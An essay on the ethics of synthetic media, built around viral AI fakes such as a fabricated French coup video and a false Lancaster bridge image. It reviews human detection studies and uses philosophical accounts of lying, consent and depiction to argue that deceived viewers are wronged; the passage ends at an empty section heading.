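# Deceived audiences and synthetic media: what disclosure, labels and watermarks owe to viewers

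## Synthetic media, the people who see it and the marks that show its origin

Synthetic media are images, audio, video and text that generative AI has produced or substantially altered. People make them for films, advertising, teaching, jokes and fraud. Public concern has mostly focused on the people depicted, such as a politician whose cloned voice delivers a speech they never gave. Less attention goes to the people who see or hear the material and mistake it for a record of real events.

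On 9 December 2025 a 17-year-old from Burkina Faso posted a video on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook, that he had made entirely with AI to look like a news report of a coup d'état in France. In it, reporters described demonstrators gathering in support of a colonel who seemed to have taken power, and police lights flashed near the Eiffel Tower. According to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025), he hoped to earn advertising money, made seven euros, and deleted the video himself once French journalists began to contact him. Facebook had told the French president, Emmanuel Macron, that the video broke none of its rules.

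Reported view counts range from 12 million to the 16 million given in Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’*. Nobody seems to have measured how many viewers were taken in, but some were, even among people who would be expected to have better information. The fact-checking site Misbar (2025) reports that an African head of state wrote to Macron to ask what was happening in France.

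Macron had reason to be annoyed, since the script was about him. But the people on screen and the television channel were invented, so nobody could complain that the video had stolen their face or voice. An image from the same month involved no person. After a small earthquake in Lancashire, in northwest England, it spread online and appeared to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while engineers inspected the bridge, which was intact. 1News (2025) counted 32 delayed services. The image is suspected to be AI-generated, but its precise origin remains unverified, according to *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS.

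These cases involve two distinct groups. The depicted person is a real person whose face, voice or conduct an item appears to show. The audience is everyone who sees, hears or reads it. Sometimes both have a complaint. For example, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) recounts that before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting. A sexual video that everyone knows to be fake can humiliate the person in it without deceiving anyone. The French coup item deceived viewers without humiliating a depicted person.

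### What makes an item synthetic

Definitions of "deepfake" often leave out the audience. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, describe the common form as a manipulated video that puts one person's face onto another person's body. The coup video was not a deepfake in that sense. A wider definition covers any synthetic image, audio or video that could pass for a genuine recording, whoever or whatever it shows. This definition is more useful for questions about viewers.

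A camera's output depends on what was in front of it. A photograph of the Lancaster bridge that night would have shown a missing arch if there had been one, but the bridge was whole. A generator works from a written description and sometimes reference pictures, so it can produce the same image of a broken bridge whether or not the real one is damaged. In *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the authority of photographs to their association with optical capture, while acknowledging that staging, darkroom work and misleading captions complicated that association long ago. Even a photograph with a false caption records something that was in front of the camera, which a generated scene does not.

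Many items mix genuine and synthetic content. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, a state-linked Iranian newspaper shared a satellite picture of heavy damage to an American naval base in Bahrain. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, found that the picture appeared to derive from genuine imagery of February 2025, because three vehicles stood in exactly the same places in both. The layout of the base was right but the damage was fabricated, although other footage confirmed that Iranian strikes had hit the site. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, count an item as synthetic for a given question only when a generative step has materially changed the feature the question is about. By that test, the Bahrain picture is synthetic as evidence of damage but still fairly good evidence of where the buildings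 are, a distinction that is hard to convey in a two-word label.

### Marks of origin and the route to the viewer

Disclosure means telling the audience, by any means, that an item is synthetic. A label is a disclosure that people can see or hear, attached to the item or shown beside it. A process label, such as "AI-generated", describes how the item was made. A harm label is a warning that the item may mislead or is false.

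A watermark is a signal embedded in the content that software can detect but people usually cannot see or hear. Google puts one called SynthID in the output of its generators, and its checker indicated that a Google tool had generated or edited the Bahrain picture.

Provenance is information about where an item came from and how it was made and changed. A signed provenance record stores that information in the file's metadata with a digital signature, so software can detect tampering. The main example is Content Credentials, which can document a file's history but does not establish that the event in the picture took place.

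A detector is software that checks or estimates whether an item is synthetic. Some detectors look for a known watermark. Others estimate from statistical traces in the image or sound alone, so their results are probabilistic.

A synthetic item passes from the generating tool to the person who posts it, then to the platform that carries it, and then to the viewer. The tool's maker can embed a watermark or attach a record of the item's origin. The poster knows how the item was made and can say so. The platform can read the marks and show a label, or it can destroy them when it compresses the file, and the viewer gets only what is left. Anyone can also copy the item and post it elsewhere, as happened when the coup video spread to X. Jia and colleagues observe that synthetic media rarely reach viewers in the form the model produced.

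Fabricated footage of the Iran war drew hundreds of millions of views, according to BBC Verify, and one clip of the Burj Khalifa in flames drew tens of millions while people in Dubai were worried about real missiles. X pays eligible users for engagement, and its head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to exploit those payments. X announced that it would temporarily stop paying creators who posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without a label. Some viewers tried to check a video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv by asking Grok, the chatbot built into X, which in many cases wrongly identified it as real.

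### How well people can tell

If viewers could spot synthetic media unaided, most of these marks would be convenient but not necessary. Researchers test this ability by showing people a mix of synthetic and genuine items and asking whether each one is synthetic. With equal numbers of both, guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

In recent studies, people correctly tell synthetic video from genuine video about 60% of the time on average. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each in November 2025, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. The clips showed everyday scenes from health, nature and entertainment. Each synthetic clip had a genuine counterpart on the same topic, and no participant saw both. Participants were right 62.5% of the time and scored almost the same on genuine and synthetic clips. Scores varied widely,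 from 45% in the weakest quarter of participants to 82% in the strongest.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar overall figure, 60%, with 87 viewers and 36 silent clips. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from a written description alone. The 43% figure comes from six clips, which designers had picked as the best of several attempts, so it is better read as a sign of what a careful deceiver can achieve than as a typical rate. Viewers also mistook genuine footage of natural scenery for AI about half the time.

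*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the kind of material that causes alarm, which neither earlier study did. The team collected 1,830 genuine clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies, gave the first frame of each to nine video generators with a text prompt, and mixed the results with the originals. Twenty reviewers marked clips as real, generated or uncertain, with three independent judgments on each. They correctly identified generated clips in 60.3% of judgments overall, but in only 45.1% for the generator Kling and 40.7% for Seedance 2.0. More than half the judgments on Seedance clips were "real". The reviewers accepted genuine crisis footage 71.9% of the time and called it generated 22.8% of the time. Twenty people is a small panel, but all of them did worse on the commercial generators than on the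 open-source ones.

Results for still images vary more, probably mostly because researchers chose different images. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult cases, mainly Midjourney portraits, and his 165 users scored 54%. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) describes a large web experiment in which participants judged one face at a time, with synthetic faces from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that these participants were about 85% accurate on both real and synthetic faces. People can therefore detect portraits from some generators, but ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger generators have followed.

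*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) is the image study closest to the Lancaster bridge case. It used six generators to imitate each of 200 authentic photographs of the sort people submit in small disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and storm damage. The 136 lay participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but their accuracy on the two strongest generators, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Flux-2-Max, was 48.5% and 51.0%, indistinguishable from guessing. Earlier research had concentrated on faces. Cracks and stains give viewers less to go on, and claims often depend on them.

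Listeners can be wrong about whose voice they hear and about whether a person is speaking at all. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* describes a 2025 experiment in which Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of more than 200 speakers. Listeners judged clone and original to be the same person on about 80% of trials, and recognised a recording as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports many accuracy results between 60% and 80%, with a low of 16% for recordings that mix genuine and synthetic speech. Scam calls may be even harder to judge. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard 16 clips of scam speech and classified six correctly on average, or 37.5%. With so few clips, a handful of misleading ones can pull the score below chance, and the errors did cluster on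 particular recordings.

People already had trouble identifying synthetic media several years ago. Nightingale and Farid found in 2022 that people were near chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. In a 2023 test, 529 listeners sorted genuine speech from synthetic with 73% accuracy. A short written request can now produce a plausible scene of almost anything in minutes, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI content became harder to distinguish from genuine content during 2025. AI text is also hard to identify. In one study, people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

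Laboratory scores could understate or overstate how well ordinary viewers spot fakes. Both everyday-video studies removed the sound, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that items combining video, audio and text seem easier to catch than text or audio alone. Ordinary viewers may therefore have clues that the participants lacked. But every participant knew that some items were fake and was told to find them, while someone scrolling through a feed has no such instruction. This second difference seems larger to me.

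People's confidence that they can recognise AI video is a poor guide to whether they will be fooled. In a Verasight survey of 1,000 American adults, taken in the same month as the experiment by Xue and colleagues, 71% were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise it. In the experiment, participants on average predicted their own score almost exactly, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points, and the lowest-scoring quarter expected to score 59% but scored 45%. Participants who were overconfident in their verdicts were also more willing to share the clips they judged genuine. This is a correlation, and the researchers asked about sharing straight after asking for the verdict, which may have affected the answers.

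People can fail to recognise a fake without changing their minds because of it. Ching and colleagues reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and found the evidence for any special persuasive power inconclusive. Their search ended in April 2024, before video generators such as Sora 2, Veo 3 and Seedance 2.0 existed, and many of the studies did not compare deepfakes with ordinary false text. Still, a case for protecting viewers that relied only on proven effects would be weak at present. It needs to explain why it is wrong to deceive someone about where an image came from, even if that person does nothing as a result. If the viewer is the one wronged, what must be disclosed, who must disclose it (the toolmaker, the poster or the platform), and does disclosure work?

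## Why deceiving a viewer wrongs the viewer

The African head of state who wrote to Macron about the coup believed, or at least suspected, something false about events in Paris, and a teenager he had never met was responsible. Most people would call the teenager a liar. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, and the narrow use is worth keeping because a fake can deceive people without containing a false sentence.

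### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The traditional definition of lying, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is telling another person something you believe to be false, intending them to believe it. The statement may turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to send his interrogators to the wrong place and accidentally names the right one, but he has still lied. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie. But lying requires a statement, made in words or some other conventional sign, such as Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. Someone who puts on a police uniform to pass as an officer deceives people without lying to them.

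True statements can also mislead. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. Genuine recordings can mislead in the same way. Roberts (2023), in *How to do things with deepfakes*, imagines someone passing off a video of a person's speech from years ago as a guide to that person's current views.

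Deceiving is broader than lying, since it covers any way of bringing someone to a false belief. In *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, deception includes actions that convey a false impression, and a person can deceive inadvertently. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) gives two examples that don't involve saying anything: a salesman paints over the rust on a car's roof, and a corrupt police officer plants drugs in someone's pocket.

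Like the paint, a fabricated video can deceive a viewer without telling her anything. If the coup video had no voices, only police lights flashing near the Eiffel Tower, a viewer who thought it was footage would still believe that those lights had flashed there. Even a fake full of speech may contain no false statement. Roberts distinguishes "closed" recordings, in which the viewer in effect overhears other people, from "open" ones, in which the speaker addresses the viewer. A faked open recording can consist entirely of a request or an order, and orders are neither true nor false. An employee who hears a cloned voice of her director telling her to make a payment falsely believes that the director has told her to pay, and she may act on that belief at once. The calls that imitated Biden before the New Hampshire primary were also open, because they urged the listener to do something.

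### Doug, who made the fake, and Hank, who shared it

Flattery and Miller judge people who handle deepfakes by whether they act honestly. On Miller's account, a person acts dishonestly when she intentionally distorts the facts as she sees them, in a context where she believes that the facts matter and that many people are likely to expect them. Lying and misleading both count as dishonest. So does bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker wants some result and does not care whether what he says is true. Honest mistakes do not count, so people who reported five thousand years ago that the Earth was flat were wrong but not dishonest.

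Flattery applies this in a post for the Blog of the APA, *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (2025). In the post's example, Doug dislikes Ethel, a politician, and it is election season. He finds videos of Frank, a racist social media creator, laughing over racist jokes with an interviewer of about Ethel's height and weight. Doug trains a model on these videos and on footage of Ethel, makes a video that seems to show Ethel laughing with Frank, and posts it widely. Hank sees the video, believes it and is shocked. He shares it, and other people believe it because of him.

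Doug is dishonest about more than the jokes. His video also implies that Ethel and Frank have met, that a camera filmed them, and that she agreed to the filming. Doug may never have thought about her agreement. Flattery and Miller consider a strict reading of "intentionally", on which he intentionally distorts only the facts he has in mind. They prefer a looser reading, on which a distortion is intentional if he would have noticed it after a moment's thought and gone ahead anyway. Doug is dishonest on both readings.

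Hank also deceives people, but he is not dishonest, because he passed on the facts as he understood them. Flattery and Miller (2024) describe a similar character, Ed, who reposts a fake. If Ed knows it is fake and wants others to believe it, reposting it parallels lying. If he knows and does not care what they believe, it parallels bullshitting. Miller (2026) argues in *The Honesty Crisis Surrounding Deepfakes* that creating and sharing deepfakes is typically dishonest. This is easier to accept for creating than for sharing, because whether sharing is typically dishonest depends on how many sharers are like Ed and how many are like Hank.

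These verdicts concern the people who make and spread the fake, and showing that they wrong the viewer takes a further argument. Hank's followers hold the same false belief about Ethel as Doug's. Doug was dishonest and Hank was not, but that does not settle whether either group has anything to complain about. Flattery and Miller also do not claim that a dishonest act is always wrong, all things considered. Families who lied to the Gestapo to hide Jews acted dishonestly, and hardly anyone blames them.

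### The argument

It has three premises.

1. Showing people something that looks like a recording, in a setting where they expect recordings, invites them to believe that the event happened in front of a camera or microphone.
2. The person showing it knows, or should know, that it did not.
3. Causing a false belief through an invitation to trust, without the believer's consent, wrongs the believer.

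It follows that the viewer has a complaint of her own, whether or not anyone else has one. None of the premises involves a depicted person, so they apply to the cases of the invented reporters and the railway bridge as well as to Ethel's. Accounts centred on the depicted person start from a different injury, and Ethel may have suffered both injuries.

The invitation in premise 1 comes from showing the deepfake to someone. Flattery and Miller are inclined to think that someone who makes a deepfake with no plan to show it is not being dishonest, since he has distorted nothing for anyone. Once he posts it, he relies on viewers to infer from the picture that the event happened, as they reasonably do with ordinary footage. Premise 2 is almost trivially true of makers, because someone who typed a description of a coup knows that no camera filmed one. It is harder to apply to people who share the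 deepfake later.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard compares three accounts of why lying is wrong. Intuitionists hold that it is wrong for no further reason. This would supply the premise, but it offers nothing to someone who doubts it, or who doubts that a picture belongs in the same category as a lie. Consequentialists hold that lies are wrong because they tend to do more harm than good. A viewer would then need evidence of harm to have a complaint, and the research on whether deepfakes change beliefs was inconclusive when Ching and colleagues reviewed it. Kantians hold that a lie violates the autonomy of the person who hears it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives a different account, in which lies are wrong because they damage the grounds for trust. Neither the Kantian account nor Shiffrin's requires the viewer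 to have lost anything.

### Interference with the viewer's reason

Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, works from an example of Kant's in which someone short of cash asks a friend to lend him $50 and promises to repay it next week, knowing that he cannot. The friend thinks she is lending him the money for a week, when she is helping him keep it. In the *Foundations of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that the victim of a false promise "cannot possibly assent to my mode of acting against him". Korsgaard stresses the word "cannot". The friend might have agreed to give him the money, but to assent to something she must know what is going on and have some power to stop it, and the lie keeps her from knowing. If she sees through the promise and hands over the money anyway, she is giving a present and only pretending to accept a promise. The borrower chose his words to get the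 money out of her, and in Korsgaard's phrase, lying "treats someone's reason as a tool".

Doug's viewers are in the friend's position. He wants Ethel to lose votes, and viewers who turn against her because of the video help him for a reason he made up. The coup video is a similar case, though less clearly. Its maker wanted advertising money, which comes from views, and people watched because they thought it was news. Viewers of a genuine report also earn money for somebody, but they get the report they came for.

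Deceiving a viewer may wrong her even if she loses nothing. Korsgaard imagines a thief who steals someone's voter registration card and votes for the candidate the owner would have chosen. The result is the same, but the thief has still wronged the owner, because the decision was the owner's to make. By this reasoning, a voter who had already decided against Ethel and votes as planned still has a complaint against Doug.

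A viewer still has a complaint when the deceiver means well. The charity Malaria No More UK released a video in which David Beckham seems to appeal for action on malaria in nine languages, although he spoke only English. Flattery and Miller accept that the message was true but call the charity partially dishonest, because it knowingly misrepresented what Beckham had said and which languages he could speak. Korsgaard is stricter. She holds that people may argue with a voter who is about to make a serious mistake but may not trick her. She accepts lying to someone for her own good only where using force on her would also be acceptable, as with small children or people who have temporarily lost their reason.

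Kant supports this less directly than his reputation suggests. His later *Metaphysical Principles of Virtue* classifies lying as a breach of duty to oneself, which would leave the viewer out. The viewer's complaint comes from Korsgaard's interpretation of his principle that people must never treat humanity merely as a means. She extends this standard to embellishing a story, or placing emphasis so as to be sure of a reaction, which would make much ordinary film editing suspect. However, she treats it as an ideal and allows people to depart from it when they are dealing with evil. Lying to a liar can be self-defence, so using a cloned voice to keep a telephone scammer talking would presumably be allowed.

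### Damage to trust

In *Speech Matters* (2014), according to a review by Simpson, Shiffrin holds that the distinctive wrong of lying is the misuse of the processes by which people reliably convey information to each other, whether or not the lie deceives anyone. She restates the argument for her critics in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019). She argues that people need rational grounds for trusting that others say what they think, most of all in the middle of a conflict, when the alternative to talking is force. If everyone knew of the liar's motive and accepted it as a reason for acting, listeners would have no rational ground for trusting speakers.

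She claims that the liar's motive is inconsistent with rational trust, and she insists that this is not a prediction about how much trust people will go on feeling. Successfully concealing a lie therefore does not remove the inconsistency. On this account, viewers who lose nothing and never find out are still wronged, because they trusted someone who had given them no good reason to.

Shiffrin's argument is harder to apply to pictures than Korsgaard's. Shiffrin separates lying from deception more sharply than the traditional definition does. In her account, a lie need not involve any intention to deceive, while deception depends on its effect on the audience and can be unintentional. Her argument about lies covers someone who posts the coup video with the words "Paris tonight", but someone who posts it without any words has not obviously lied. In that case she would start from the value of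 having accurate beliefs and ask when the speaker is responsible for protecting them and when the listener is.

The argument about lies can reasonably be extended to recordings. People use recordings to tell each other what happened, and posting a clip in a news feed often amounts to saying "this took place". A person who exploits that practice acts on a motive that, if generally accepted, would leave nobody with grounds for relying on such posts. But the extension holds only as far as posting a clip amounts to telling viewers that something happened, which is plausible for a clip that imitates a news report but doubtful for one added to a stream of jokes. Korsgaard's version of the argument covers both, since she applies it to any attempt to steer someone's reactions other than by appeal to reason.

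Simpson objects that Shiffrin exaggerates what a lie puts at risk. Most people live on decent terms with people who have sometimes lied to them, and if communities can rebuild relations with violent people, as Shiffrin hopes, they can presumably do so with deceitful ones. He suggests that her insights support ordinary reasons against deceiving, which an emergency can override. Shiffrin replied to similar objections that her argument does not depend on how resilient a culture is, and added that she thinks this resilience is fading. Simpson's view is enough to support the viewer's complaint, since a teenager hoping for advertising money was not facing an emergency.

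### Settings where nobody expects recordings

Premise 1 does not apply everywhere. A film studio does not wrong its audience by showing a superhero tossing a train carriage, because nobody in the cinema expects a record of events. Sometimes the content makes this clear. In 2019 a video of Jennifer Lawrence with Steve Buscemi's face went viral, and Flattery and Miller think its maker was most likely not dishonest, since a reasonable viewer could see that it was a joke. Sometimes the place makes it clear, as on a forum that everyone knows is for celebrity deepfakes. Shiffrin similarly describes a "justified suspended context", in which there is good reason to suspend the presumption that people are being truthful, as when a guest makes polite remarks to a host. The argument does not cover these settings, because they contain no invitation for the viewer to accept.

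In many settings, though, audiences expect some parts to be real and others to be invented. Readers of historical fiction expect the period to be roughly right but don't expect the conversations to be real. The film *Rogue One* (2016) put the likeness of the dead actor Peter Cushing over a stand-in, and some viewers probably assumed Cushing had been alive to play the part. Clips also move between settings. Flattery and Miller hold that someone who posts a fake on the deepfake forum, hoping it will spread to people who take it for real, is dishonest when he posts it.

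Disclosure can change the setting too, but Flattery and Miller think it does so only if the poster adds it in order to prevent deception and believes that it will work. Someone who adds a label to stay out of legal trouble, while hoping that people will miss it, is still dishonest. So is a distributor who puts the notice in the closing credits, knowing that many viewers will have stopped watching. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a crude fake in which Donald Trump urged Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. Some viewers believed it even though it ended with him saying that the video was fake.

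A more general version of the objection is that people will soon stop expecting any recording to be genuine, and then no fake will deceive anyone. Flattery and Miller accept that deepfakes would seldom be dishonest in such a world, but doubt it will come soon, if ever. The crisis-footage experiment by Liang and colleagues gives their doubt some support, since its reviewers knew that some clips were fake and still mistook many of those for real.

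This defence is also odd because anyone who makes a convincing fake relies on the expectation that, according to the defence, has gone. On Korsgaard's reading, an action passes one of Kant's tests if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone did it. False stories told as jokes pass because they amuse people without deceiving them, but a fake meant to convince fails because it works only while most people are posting real footage.

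### People who share in good faith

Hank is the difficult case for premise 2 because he did not know the clip was synthetic. Whether he should have known depends on what it is fair to ask of him. Shiffrin says that people must take due care not to pass on inaccurate information, but she leaves open how much. Due care can hardly mean looking harder at the clip, given how often people fail to tell synthetic video from genuine. It might mean finding out who first posted it, or writing "is this real?" above it instead of expressing shock. The head of state who wrote to Macron did something like that.

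The two groundings of premise 3 can lead to different conclusions about Hank. On Korsgaard's account, he does not use his followers as tools, since he sincerely believes he is giving them a good reason to think badly of Ethel. Under Shiffrin's duty of care, he can still be at fault for negligence if he ignored something obvious. If he did not, he has not wronged his followers, and the argument does not cover his case.

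Hank's followers still have a complaint against Doug. Doug posted the video to spread it, and it would spread through people like Hank. So Hank was himself deceived, even though he also helped deceive his followers.

### Careless and willing viewers

Anyone who saw the coup video could have checked a French news site, but failing to check does not make viewers solely to blame for being deceived. Korsgaard argues that poor judgment does not disqualify a person from voting, and that others must still respect her reason. Similarly, a salesman who hides a defect under fresh paint cheats the buyer, even if the buyer was careless not to look.

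Shiffrin's view is less one-sided, since it allows that a listener may form a false belief through her own error and that whether the speaker ought to have prevented it can be a complicated question. This weakens the argument against makers who gave viewers a fair chance to avoid the mistake. It would be hard to blame the maker of the Buscemi video if someone took it for a genuine recording. It is also hard to blame makers for misleading audiences they had no reason to expect, and Flattery's 2025 definition of dishonesty covers only distortions to people whom the agent reasonably foresees in the audience. Neither limit does much to excuse the maker of a realistic clip on an open platform, because that maker can foresee almost anyone watching it.

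Some viewers want to believe what a deceptive video shows them. Shiffrin discusses a speaker whose audience is already so eager to agree with him that an opponent cannot get a fair hearing. He may bear no blame for their eagerness if he could not reasonably have known about it. She says that deception raises similar questions of responsibility. Doug, however, knew that some viewers were ready to think the worst of Ethel. He made his video with them in mind and is exploiting their readiness.

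Korsgaard distinguishes agreeing to remain uninformed from agreeing to be deceived. Her example is a patient who tells her doctor not to reveal a fatal illness, even if she asks. The patient has agreed to remain uninformed, and if she does ask, she cannot be certain that the answer is true. The participants in the detection experiments agreed to something similar, since they knew that they would see fakes but not which ones. A partisan who hopes that Ethel is a racist has not consented to anything like this, because wanting the claim to be true is different from wanting Doug to invent the evidence. Another viewer may enjoy the clip without caring whether it is real. If he forms no belief about Ethel, he has not been deceived, and the argument does not cover him.

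### Beliefs that do no harm

Many fakes concern nothing important. One smartphone app, Sway, made videos that put the user's face on a skilled dancer. Flattery and Miller count posting such a video as a mild form of bullshitting when viewers would expect it to be genuine. Political fakes can be trivial too. Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice* describes the writer's surprise at how banal the first deepfake that fooled them was, when they had expected something momentous, such as a fake speech by a world leader.

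Both groundings imply that a viewer has a complaint if a synthetic video deceives her into believing that her neighbour can dance. We should concede that the complaint is very small. Many people will find it absurd that she has one at all, and a consequentialist can explain their reaction by saying that she wasn't wronged because she wasn't harmed. But Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, argue that a deception can be morally objectionable and still permissible. They compare a colleague who lets AI tidy up her meeting notes and accepts the compliments with a family friend who reads out a eulogy that AI wrote. Both deceive, but the deception about the notes hardly matters, while the mourners care whether the words came from the friend. Even the eulogy might be permissible if grief had left the friend unable to write one in time and she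 endorsed every word.

This objection limits the weight of the viewer's complaint but does not remove it. Sahebi and Montefiore add that what counts as trivial depends on the setting. Undisclosed spell-checking is usually trivial, but not at a spelling bee. With pictures, triviality also depends on who is looking. A fake image of a broken bridge may be only a joke to the person who posts it, but the engineers who decide whether trains can cross still have to inspect the bridge.

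## Wrongs to viewers and wrongs to the people depicted

In Doug's video, Ethel laughs at racist jokes with a man she has never met. The video gives her voters a false belief about her. Ethel's complaint is different, because she knows she never laughed. Philosophers who write about deepfakes have mostly tried to explain complaints like hers, and they disagree about how much it would matter if the video were labeled or meant as a joke.

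### Objection, deception and intent

De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that deepfakes are "morally suspect" but not wrong in themselves. The makers of the documentary *Welcome to Chechnya* used the technology to disguise persecuted witnesses, and companies are developing it to restore the voices of patients who can no longer speak. In her view, whether a particular deepfake is wrong depends on whether the depicted person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended.

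A husband who makes a deepfake of his wife on a late-night talk show does not deceive her, since she knows she was never on it, and an explicit warning can prevent deception among strangers too. Intent matters separately from deception. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician whose campaign team commissions an audio clip in which he seems to abuse a minority. The clip is recognisably fake so that he can disown it, but the team hopes that the resulting ethnic tension will win him votes. The clip is wrong even though he agreed to it and no listener is fooled. The minority has the strongest complaint, although its members may be neither viewers nor people depicted.

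De Ruiter gives the three factors unequal weight. She argues that the distinctive wrong of deepfakes is using data that represent someone's face or voice to portray them realistically in a way they would object to. Deception cannot be what is distinctive, because deceivers have many other tools. Her first reason, drawn from Kant, is that the maker ignores the person's will and uses them as a mere means. But Kant identifies people with their minds, which does not explain why a picture of a face should matter so much. She therefore adds the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people are their bodies rather than having them. Others recognise us and deal with us through our faces and voices. One woman who found her face in a sexual deepfake said she desperately wanted to say "That's not me!"

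De Ruiter derives from this a right to digital self-representation, which lets people control only highly realistic portrayals that manipulate their image or voice. She limits her analysis to deepfakes of real people, so it does not cover invented faces such as those of the imaginary reporters in the coup video. She accepts that deception can undermine viewers' autonomy but says little about what viewers can demand.

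### Authority over one's own face

Suppose a man makes a sexual deepfake of a woman from photographs she has posted online, with a technical guarantee that nobody else will ever see it or learn that it exists. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, takes this example from the philosopher Carl Öhman and argues that the man still wrongs her. Her reputation, career and peace of mind are unaffected, so harm cannot explain the wrong. Kirkpatrick compares the man to a trespasser who damages nothing, and to someone who secretly breaks a promise not to photograph a friend. Philosophers call such acts bare wrongings. Kirkpatrick explains them by people's interest in deciding who may do what with their property and, he adds, with their faces and voices.

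His next example removes the falsehood as well. A deepfaker restages a scene a pornographic actor really performed, frame by frame, using a body double, and then adds the actor's face. The result misrepresents nothing the actor did, and the original is already public. Kirkpatrick thinks the actor still has a complaint, and compares the case to a forged cheque. A owes B £50 and means to pay, but B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. B receives only what A owed, but the payment was A's to make. In the same way, the deepfaker takes over the actor's authority to decide which performances are theirs.

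On this view, a label cannot right the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible. A watermark may keep viewers from being deceived, but the maker has still used the person's face without permission.

Kirkpatrick distinguishes depictions from simulations to answer the objection that an interest this broad would forbid too much, such as showing a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger or drawing a politician without asking. In a depiction, an artist interprets someone through the artist's own skill. A deepfake is a simulation, which processes data about a person's face or voice to produce a performance that appears to be that person's own. The distinction works well for a cartoon and a cloned voice. It is harder to apply to an impressionist who telephones people while pretending to be a politician, because the impressionist presents the performance as the politician's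 without processing any data. Kirkpatrick also concedes that he has no decisive argument against readers who see a private deepfake as little more than a fantasy.

Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, extends this line of thought to interactive replicas. His examples come from *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, in which an engineer, Geordi La Forge, has the ship's computer simulate Leah Brahms, a specialist whose technical records he is consulting. He becomes attached to the simulation, and the real Brahms is angry when she later discovers it. La Forge knew throughout that he was talking to a computer, so only Brahms has a complaint. Young proposes a presumptive claim against unauthorised interactive replicas rather than an absolute ban.

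### Consent to an image

Many objections to ordinary pornography concern the abuse of performers during filming. Making a deepfake doesn't involve filming the person it shows, so her grounds for objecting are less obvious. Benn's *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* argues that the person depicted can object because nobody obtained her consent to the image. Consent to an act is separate from consent to a picture of it. For example, if a hidden camera in a holiday flat records a couple having sex, the recording wrongs them even though they consented to the sex.

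Benn rejects the more familiar explanations based on defamation and privacy. Defamation requires damage to someone's reputation, and a picture of a person having ordinary sex need not disgrace anyone. Privacy comes closer, but a deepfake exposes no private event, because none took place. She focuses instead on what makes an image "of" someone. It can be of them because it resembles them, or because of what she calls a material connection, which links a photograph to whoever was in front of the camera, even if it is too blurred for anyone to recognise them. Both connections can survive editing. Someone who adds sexual material to a woman's ordinary holiday photograph turns it into pornography, and her consent to the original does not carry over. Children cannot consent at all, so sexual deepfakes of them always wrong them.

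Resemblance alone may not be enough to make someone the subject of an image. In an example Benn borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling across sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, but it has not drawn Churchill. By the same reasoning, a real journalist who happened to look like a reporter in the coup video would not thereby be its subject. Relying on the material connection could instead count too many people, because generators learn from photographs of real people. Benn thinks that one pixel of someone's photograph is probably too little to require their consent, but she does not say how much would be enough. If any amount were enough, everyone whose pictures had trained a generator might have a claim against any pornography made with it.

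Benn concentrates on sexual images, but she suggests that the same argument applies to using someone's picture to sell a product or to fabricate a political speech. "Fictions can wrong real people," she writes, and they can do so whether or not anyone believes them.

### People who know and people who are known

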